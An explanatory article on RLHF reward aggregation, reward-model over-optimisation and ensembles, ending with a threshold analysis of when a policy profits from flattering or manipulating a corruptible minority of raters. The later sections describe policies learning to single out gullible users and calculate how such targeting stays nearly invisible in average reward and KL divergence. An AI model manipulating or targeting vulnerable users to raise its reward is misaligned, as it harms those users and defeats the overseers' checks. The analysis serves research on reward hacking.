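# How a policy can exploit a corruptible minority of raters when its reward is their average grade

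## Rewards averaged over many raters, and how they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write down a formula for an engaging story, but most people can say which of two stories they prefer. People judge responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then changes the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted grades.

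Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that turns a prompt into a response. A *rater* is anyone or anything whose grade enters the reward, including paid annotators, users who press thumbs-up, and AI models acting as judges. Most rewards pool the grades of many raters. Pooling protects well against careless raters, but much less well when the policy can raise a few raters' grades without serving them, because the policy may then get a higher reward by targeting those raters than by being useful to everyone.

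### From a response to a grade

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each to save money, so a reward "averaged over many raters" need not mean that many people looked at the same response.

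Raters can also score a single response, say from 1 to 5, or press thumbs up or down while using a product. Lambert reports that it is common to train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information.

### From many grades to one number

When several raters grade the same response, someone has to choose an *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns their grades into one reward. Suppose ten raters grade a response on a scale from 1 to 10 and give it 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 10 and 10.

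| Rule | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add all ten grades and divide by ten | 6.0 |
| Median | Halfway between the fifth and sixth grades in order | 5.0 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.1 | Drop the lowest and the highest grade, average the other eight | 5.75 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.2 | Drop the two lowest and two highest, average the other six | 5.33 |
| Minimum | The lowest grade | 4.0 |

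The *trimming level* α is the fraction of grades dropped at each end. An α of 0.1 leaves one of the two 10s, which still raises the trimmed mean, while an α of 0.2 removes both.

Statisticians compare such rules by their *breakdown point*, the share of corrupted grades above which a rule no longer gives any guarantee. Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, put it at zero for the mean and one half for the median. For a trimmed mean it is α. The figure of zero assumes that a single grade can be arbitrarily large, so it overstates the mean's weakness in practice. On a five-point scale, Garcin and colleagues calculate, a hotel with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 needs 17 extra one-star reviews before its mean drops to 4. If the rule takes the minimum grade, one hostile rater can pull the result down to the bottom of the scale, but raising it requires raising every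 low grade.

Real datasets use rules that fit none of these names exactly. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three annotators score each response, added two more when the first three were more than two points apart on a five-point scale, and kept the three scores in closest agreement. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706, and to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. Clearer instructions to the annotators may explain some of the increase. Some of it also results from the selection itself, because the researchers and their vendor threw out about half of all annotations, and disagreement was one of the reasons.

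Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded. If five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −3 and −3, the rule discards both scores of −3 and the result is 2. This helps if the first response fooled the two annotators who preferred it, but if they were the only ones who checked the facts, the dataset records the wrong response as better.

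### Fitting a reward model

Training needs far more grades than people can supply, so developers fit a *reward model*: a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its prediction of how raters would judge the response. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which links the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses to the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

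Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

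The formula has no term for which rater made the choice. If 70 raters out of 100 prefer A and 30 prefer B, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(70/30), about 0.85, and it would do the same for 100 identical raters who each choose A 70% of the time. The fit therefore pools raters even when each comparison has only one rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning combines differing raters by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many alternatives the voters place below it, so the result isn't quite a mean.

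A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can rank two responses differently from their mean values. Suppose six raters value response A at 5 and response B at 4, while four others value A at 1 and B at 5. B has the higher mean, 4.4 to 3.4, but six of the ten raters prefer A. The reward model will also favour A, because a comparison records which response a rater preferred but not by how much.

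### Raising the number

Reinforcement learning then works in a loop. The policy gets a prompt and writes a response, the reward model returns a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this can push the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty:

$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

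Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π and π_start are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence*, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the starting model wrote a response one time in a hundred and the policy now writes it half the time, the penalty for that response is β ln 50, or about 3.9β. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

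The KL penalty depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the change does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small, well-aimed changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with little KL divergence. This matters a good deal when only a minority of raters can be exploited, because a policy that moved by 4 nats on 2 per cent of its prompts and not at all on the rest would have an average divergence of only 0.08 nats.

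The *proxy reward* is the grade that training maximises. The *true reward* is the quality or benefit that developers want the grade to measure, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The two often rise together at first. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues traced this pattern by using a second reward model to stand in for the true reward. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores better on new prompts too, but the higher scores no longer reflect higher quality.

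### Four ways for grades to go wrong

Take ten raters again, on the scale from 1 to 10, and a response that deserves a 5.

Raters get tired, misread sentences or waver, and averaging their grades reduces the resulting error. If each grade carries independent *noise* with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of ten grades has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the mean of a hundred has one of 0.2. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), using the most common answer of three labelers instead of one labeler's answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

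Noise still does harm once a policy optimises against it, because some of the best-scoring responses are merely lucky. In a toy model from Gao and colleagues, the share of a response's lead that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If true quality has a variance of 1 and one rater's noise has a variance of 4, a fifth of the lead is real. Averaging ten raters cuts the noise variance to 0.4 and raises the real share to 71 per cent. In both cases the true reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain over-optimisation.

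Averaging does not remove a *shared bias*. If all ten raters add a point for a confident tone, the mean rises to 6, and it would be 6 with ten thousand raters. The median and the trimmed mean don't help, because every grade has moved by the same amount. Lambert lists several biases that are common in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's own views. Instructions to raters can add more. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward modesty about what one knows. Testing the finished policy on the same raters will not expose such a bias. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) calls that kind of test "perilous" because it shows only that the policy has fitted the raters.

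Suppose two of the ten raters are *corruptible*, meaning that a response can raise their grades without serving them. An honest, useful response earns 5 from everyone, for a mean of 5.0. A flattering, less useful one earns 4 from eight raters and 10 from the two corruptible ones, for a mean of 5.2. The flattering response gets the higher reward although it serves nobody better. The *corruptible share*, written ε, is 0.2 here. A thousand raters with the same ε would also give a mean of 5.2, so a larger sample doesn't help. If the reward were the median grade instead, the honest response would win with 5 against 4.

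A reward model fitted to comparisons has the same weakness in a milder form. If 90 raters split evenly between a plain response and a flattering one, and another ten always pick the flattering one, the flattering response wins by 55 to 45 and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. Each rater has only one vote, however strong their preference, but a few votes can still decide which response wins when the other raters are indifferent.

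Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call such raters "gameable", meaning that harmful means can influence them to give positive feedback. In their simulations, a policy learned to single out these users when they made up 2 per cent of the total. Some people want validation more than advice, and some press thumbs-up before the bad consequences arrive. But when a chatbot claims to have booked a flight and the booking failed, no user can see the failure. Williams and colleagues treat this blindness as affecting all users equally, which makes it closer to a shared bias, in the terms used above, than to a minority's weakness.

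A shared bias, such as a taste for confident prose, affects nearly every rater's grades from the first batch onwards. With a corruptible minority, the error is confined to a few raters, and it appears and grows as the policy learns to cause it. The two corruptible raters may grade exactly like the other eight as long as the starting policy seldom flatters anyone, so an audit of the raters before training finds nothing wrong. The difference in timing is partly one of degree, because a policy can also exploit a shared taste by writing ever more confidently. But only the minority leaves a gap between raters, which a median or a trimmed mean can use.

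Finally, raters may *misreport* for their own ends. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a product with five ratings and a mean of 4. A sixth rater thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 would move the mean to 3.83, but a 1 would move it to 3.5, closer to what the rater wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly conclude that annotators have an incentive to vote tactically, because fitting a reward model to their comparisons works like a vote. These raters distort their grades without any influence from the policy, but the policy still learns from them.

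### Three questions about any pooled reward

When the raters are people, the policy may exploit lonely users or hurried annotators. A reward model or an AI judge has no interests for a response to serve, so exploiting it harms whoever later relies on the response.

In the example above, the policy could not tell raters apart, so everyone got the flattering response, and eight lower grades nearly cancelled two high ones. Suppose instead that each rater's messages reveal whether they are corruptible. The policy can then practise *targeting*, giving the flattering response to the two corruptible raters and the honest response to the other eight. Those eight grades go back to 5, and the mean rises from 5.2 to 6.0.

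In *recipient grading*, the person who wrote the prompt also grades the response, as with a thumbs-up button. Each response has only one grade, so there is no median to take, and grades are pooled only across different people's prompts during training. In *panel grading*, separately drawn raters judge the response, and several can judge the same one. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, of whether prompt authors should be allowed to grade the answers they receive, since this tends to encourage flattery. Panel members, however, have to guess what the prompt's author wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged about their own labelers.

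## Over-optimising a learned reward model when the true reward is known

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges because having people judge thousands of responses at every stage of training would cost too much. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

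They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10 nats for best-of-60,000.

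One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would still say sponge, so the gold score is the truth only by definition. Scores vary erratically like this on single prompts, but averages over many prompts are smooth.

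### The curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the average gold reward R, measured as the gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so the values of b in the two formulas aren't comparable.

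For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it is a²/4b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gold reward there is 1. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from about 22,000 responses increases d to 3 and lowers the gold reward to 0.75. At d = 4 the policy is no better than when it started. Halving b would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its height is bd.

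The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a formula with two free constants can fit many hump-shaped curves. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, and the team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

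As the number of parameters in the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training it on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

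The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. In effect, it stopped training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and a small penalty was more useful in later experiments with ensembles.

They attribute most of the decline to proxies scoring responses unlike any in their training data. If longer answers were better in every training example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get, and the policy will keep lengthening them well past the point where length helps. Collecting fresh labels during training should reduce this. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. They derived this from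 their formula and did not test it.

### What later work changed

Some newer methods have no separate reward model to exploit. *Direct alignment algorithms*, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. As a stand-in for the true reward, it used GPT-4's judgements of each policy's summaries against the ones in the dataset.

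Win rates still rose and then fell. When the constraint on KL divergence was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and got worse from then on. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their curve, so these results don't favour either of those two formulas over the other.

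Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is relevant to raters who disagree. Suppose a dataset has one prompt and two comparisons, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then satisfies DPO's training objective, including one that gives both almost none and puts nearly all the probability on a response C that nobody has graded. Conflicting grades can allow this even when none of them are corrupt.

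Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The argument for the data limit is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they say nothing about the quality of any others. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The permitted KL divergence should grow with log M as well, because any further movement has no information behind it.

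To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels and the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0 per cent. That difference is too small to distinguish the two, although the larger proxies favoured √log M. With noisy labels, √log M explained between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy, so it is still unclear how well the law describes reinforcement learning.

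### One gold rater

Every experiment so far has a single source of truth. In Gao and colleagues' design, the policy exploits the proxy where it differs from the gold model. There is only one rater, so there is no minority of raters.

The design also cannot detect a corruptible rater. Anything that raises the gold score counts as an improvement, so if flattery raised it, the graph would show the policy getting better. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their setting leaves out the possibility that labels differ from what people actually want. They also do not expect their policies to be capable of actively manipulating the proxy, and they warn that the curves might no longer hold for policies that are.

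The remedies above are limited because a bigger reward model, more comparisons and fresh labels all bring the proxy closer to the raters' grades. If some raters reward flattery, a more accurate proxy better predicts the higher grades they give it.

### Five reward models as a panel

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same response. It resembles a small panel of raters, and it lets researchers compare aggregation rules while a policy optimises against them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed. They compared optimising the mean score with optimising the minimum (*worst-case optimisation*) and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (*uncertainty-weighted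 optimisation*), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a bad response exploits one member and gets scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, while an honest response gets 5.5 from all five. The mean ranks the bad response higher, by 6 to 5.5. The worst-case rule ranks the honest one higher, by 5.5 to 5. The bad response's scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted rule gives it 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, well below the honest response's 5.5.

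The experiments partly supported this. Coste and colleagues ran each one twice, once with clean labels and once with 25 per cent of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent on clean labels and 75 per cent on noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did on noisy labels.

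Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger to remove over-optimisation, and this reduced performance considerably.

The win rates below give a sense of how much the choice of rule mattered for the final policies. Each is the percentage of comparisons, judged by the gold model, that the ensemble's policy won against policies optimised on a single reward model. The labels were noisy in every case.

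| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The gap is small for best-of-n and about 7 or 8 points for reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning figures have standard deviations of more than 3 points. Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five members disagreed during reinforcement learning on noisy labels. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. One would expect this if maximising the mean led the policy towards responses that a few members overrated.

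*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the three rules are versions of one. Imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the lowest-scoring members of the ensemble but pays a price c for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. For k members with scores r₁ to r_k, the result is

$$-c \,\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/c}\right)$$

When the penalty c is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean score, and when c is near zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule.

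The full formula and its bell-curve version give different results for scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, which are far from a bell curve. With c = 1, the full formula gives 5.22 and the bell-curve version gives 4, which is below the lowest score. With c = 10, the full formula gives 5.82, and the bad response beats the honest one again. A cautious rule therefore protects against a fooled minority only if it is cautious enough, and a developer who cannot see the true reward has no obvious way to choose c.

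Applying these rules to people raises a further difficulty. All five reward models predict the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. But five people may disagree because a response helped one of them much more than the others. The variance penalty would subtract the same two points from that response as from a manipulative one.

### Errors that every member shares

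Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with human preference data. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, when a model learns to predict preferences. In the other, each member was pretrained separately, which takes far more compute.

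Only differences between scores affect a reward model's predictions, so one ensemble member can give consistently lower scores than another that is equally good. The minimum might then always come from whichever member happened to score low. To prevent this, the team first added a term to the training objective that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero, which makes medians and minimums across members meaningful.

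The reward models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. On the Reddit summaries, the accuracy of the largest ones varied by less than a percentage point. But when two of them with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two that shared pretraining. Models that shared pretraining also tended to overrate the same responses.

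That mattered more than the aggregation rule. The next table gives results for reinforcement learning on the summaries, with the weakest KL penalty and reward models of 770 million parameters. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, supplied the scores. A policy trained against a single member scored 1.43.

| Rule | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.56 | 2.04 |
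| Median | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.58 | 2.02 |

Changing the rule for combining the reward models' scores moves the final score by at most 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for changing the ensemble's members. In best-of-64 sampling with the largest reward models and separate pretraining, the mean won 90.0 per cent of comparisons with the starting policy, slightly more than the two more cautious rules, the median (88.9) and the minimum (88.3). With the smallest reward models, both cautious rules did slightly better than the mean.

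Policies could over-optimise even the better ensembles. With the smallest reward models and separate pretraining, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 under the ensemble mean and from −0.46 to −1.78 under a single reward model. These figures may overstate how well the ensembles did, because the scoring model learned from the same data and may make the same errors. The team saw more over-optimisation when they used a separate language model as judge.

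Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies wrote. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways.

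None of the rules can detect this shared bias, not even the variance penalty, because members that all overrate a list by the same amount don't disagree. Worst-case optimisation works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and here every member did. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are useful for flagging borderline cases but are overconfident about responses far from their training data. The policy moves towards those responses, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

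Gleave and Irving ran into a similar problem in 2022. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement within their ensembles was only weakly related to actual error, which they attributed partly to all the members coming from one language model. Panels of closely related AI judges face the same risk.

Limited computing resources push developers towards ensembles of this kind. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and in their simplest form the members differ only by random seed. The members share even more in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which puts ten scoring heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The ten heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 90. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found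 that ensembles with small trainable additions inside the model resisted exploitation better than ones that differed only in their final layer. Worst-case aggregation has also spread to DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several trained policies.

When a minority of human raters is corruptible, the ensemble members' training data matters at least as much as their pretraining. In the earlier example, ten of the hundred raters always choose the flattering response and the rest split evenly. If all five members learn from all hundred raters, each scores the flattering response the same 0.2 higher, so there is no disagreement for a cautious rule to use.

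Suppose instead that each member learns from its own twenty raters. If the ten corruptible raters are spread evenly, each group has two and every member still learns a lead of 0.2. If all ten are in one group, that group votes 15 to 5 and its member learns a lead of 1.1, while the other four learn a lead of zero. The mean lead is still about 0.2, but the median and the minimum are zero. An ensemble can therefore help against corruptible raters, but only if developers can group most of them together.

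## A threshold calculation for a corruptible minority

A developer who cannot group the corruptible raters can still ask how many of them it takes for manipulation to raise a policy's average grade. Gupta (2026) derives a formula for this in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*. Aryan Gupta posted the note on his own website in June 2026, without peer review. The project's repository, *rldf* by aryan-cs, lists every experiment as pending, including one that would test the formula, so for now the formula is supported only by its algebraic derivation.

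Gupta's wider proposal is to grade what happens after simulated users act on a response, rather than the response itself. The threshold formula doesn't depend on this proposal. It assumes only a population of faithful and corruptible raters who grade responses from 0 to 1. A faithful rater's grade matches, on average, how much the response benefits them. A corruptible rater gives a manipulative response a fixed high grade, regardless of how much it benefits them.

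### From two averages to a threshold

Suppose every rater sees the same answer, which is either honest or manipulative. The honest answer earns an average grade of W\*. The manipulative one earns W† from faithful raters and G from corruptible ones, where W† is lower than W\* and G is at least as high as W\*. If a share ε of the raters is corruptible, the manipulation has the higher mean when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W^\dagger + \varepsilon\,G > W^*$$

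The left side equals W† + ε(G − W†). Subtracting W† from both sides and dividing by G − W†, which is positive, gives the threshold:

$$\varepsilon > \varepsilon^* = \frac{W^* - W^\dagger}{G - W^\dagger}$$

The numerator is what the manipulation loses with each faithful rater. The denominator is how much more it gets from a corruptible rater than from a faithful one. Gupta states that ε\* lies strictly between 0 and 1, but his assumptions allow G to equal W\*, in which case ε\* is 1 and no minority is large enough. This slip doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

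Gupta's note has no numerical examples, so the ones below are not from it. Let G be 1 and let the honest answer earn 0.70. If the manipulation is worth 0.68 to faithful raters, the threshold is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25 per cent. If it is worth only 0.30 to them, the threshold is 0.40/0.70, or 57 per cent, so the corruptible raters would have to be a majority. When the reward is the mean grade, then, a small minority can tip the choice only towards a manipulation that is worth nearly as much to the other raters as the honest answer.

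Gupta also assumes that corruptible raters grade the honest answer at its true worth, and he adds that dropping this assumption only strengthens the case for a more robust rule than the mean. In fact it depends on which way their grades move. If they give the honest answer a grade of H, the same algebra (again not in the note) puts the threshold at

$$\frac{W^* - W^\dagger}{(W^* - W^\dagger) + (G - H)}$$

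If the corruptible raters resent an honest answer and give it 0.30, the threshold in the first example falls from 6.25 to 2.8 per cent. If they grade everything generously and give the honest answer 0.90, the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent.

### When the policy can tell raters apart

Gupta uses the formula to explain the finding by Williams and colleagues that a policy learns manipulation when 2 per cent of users are corruptible. He argues that G matters more than ε. But G cannot exceed 1, and in the second example above it is already 1, with a threshold of 57 per cent. For the threshold to fall to 2 per cent when an honest answer is graded 0.70, faithful raters would have to grade the manipulation at least 0.694. A gambler who wants to stop is unlikely to grade encouragement to keep gambling that highly.

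The formula also predicts the wrong behaviour. It compares giving everybody one answer with giving everybody the other, so above the threshold everybody should get the manipulative one, but Williams and colleagues' policy singled out the corruptible users for manipulation.

Targeting under recipient grading accounts for both facts. If the policy is honest with everyone, its average reward is W\*. If it manipulates only the corruptible users, the average is

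$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W^* + \varepsilon\,G = W^* + \varepsilon\,(G - W^*)$$

The gain is positive for any ε above zero, as long as G is higher than W\*, so the threshold is zero. W† no longer affects the calculation, because faithful raters never see the manipulation. Gupta reaches the same threshold by noting that if only corruptible users receive the manipulation and grade it, its average grade is G. Elsewhere in the note, he cites both this argument and the threshold formula to explain the 2 per cent result, and this argument explains it much better. Williams and colleagues say that a policy can maximise its reward in their setting only by treating the two kinds of user differently.

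With ε at 2 per cent, an honest grade of 0.70 and G at 1, the average reward rises by 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006. If single grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, a developer would need roughly 9,000 conversations before the change and another 9,000 after it to distinguish this rise from chance, and would probably take it for a small improvement. If the manipulation is worth 0.30 to the people who get it, the average true benefit falls by 0.008. But the policy learns from individual graded responses, and in conversations with corruptible raters the manipulative response earns 0.30 more than the honest one.

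Real policies can only estimate who is corruptible. Suppose a policy assigns probability p to the current user being corruptible. Manipulation then has an expected grade of pG + (1 − p)W†, and it beats honesty when p is above the ε\* of the first formula. That formula therefore still applies under recipient grading if ε is read as the corruptible share among users who look alike to the policy. When the policy has no information about its raters, p is the corruptible share of the whole population. Williams and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation with paid annotators, where only tricks that work on average are worth learning.

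If 2 per cent of users are corruptible, how strong must the evidence be that a particular user is one of them? By Bayes' rule, a cue that is L times as common among corruptible users as among the others multiplies the prior odds of 2 to 98 by L. The figures below assume an honest grade of 0.70 and a G of 1, and none of them come from Gupta or from Williams and colleagues.

| Value of the manipulation to faithful raters (W†) | Probability needed (ε\*) | How many times as common the cue must be (L) |
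|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 6.25% | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 16 |
| 0.30 | 57% | 65 |

A profile that describes the user as gullible, unlike a vague hint, could easily be 65 times as common in one group as in the other. In one variant of their experiment, Williams and colleagues gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with corruptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. The researchers expect these proportions to shift with the share of corruptible users, as the calculation implies for a policy that is unsure which kind of user it is talking to.

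### What a KL penalty does about rare conversations

The KL penalty gives a small group of raters no special protection, even though exploiting them adds little to the average reward. Conversations that make up 2 per cent of the total have a 2 per cent weight in both the average reward and the average penalty. The factor of 0.02 multiplies both, so it does not affect which response is best in those conversations.

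Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set out the known solution. For each prompt x, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives a response y the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), which is about diffusion models, expresses the same result as a ratio between two outputs. Applied to a corruptible user, the odds of the manipulative response against the honest one equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e to the power (G − W\*)/β. There is no ε anywhere in this.

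Suppose the starting model writes the manipulative response a millionth as often as the honest one. With β = 0.05, the reward gap of 0.30 multiplies the odds by about 400, and manipulation stays very rare. With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by 3.3 million, and the policy manipulates about 77 per cent of the time. So a strong enough penalty does prevent manipulation. But protecting 2 per cent of users takes the same β as protecting all of them, and that β makes the improvements in every other conversation smaller. Gupta's note treats the penalty only as a drawback.

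A small average divergence can also include very large changes in a few conversations. A policy that moves 20 nats can make a response nearly certain even if the starting model gave it a probability of about one in 485 million. If the policy does this in only 2 per cent of conversations, it adds just 0.4 nats to the average. A policy that moved 0.4 nats in every conversation could make a response certain only if the starting model already wrote it at least two-thirds of the time.

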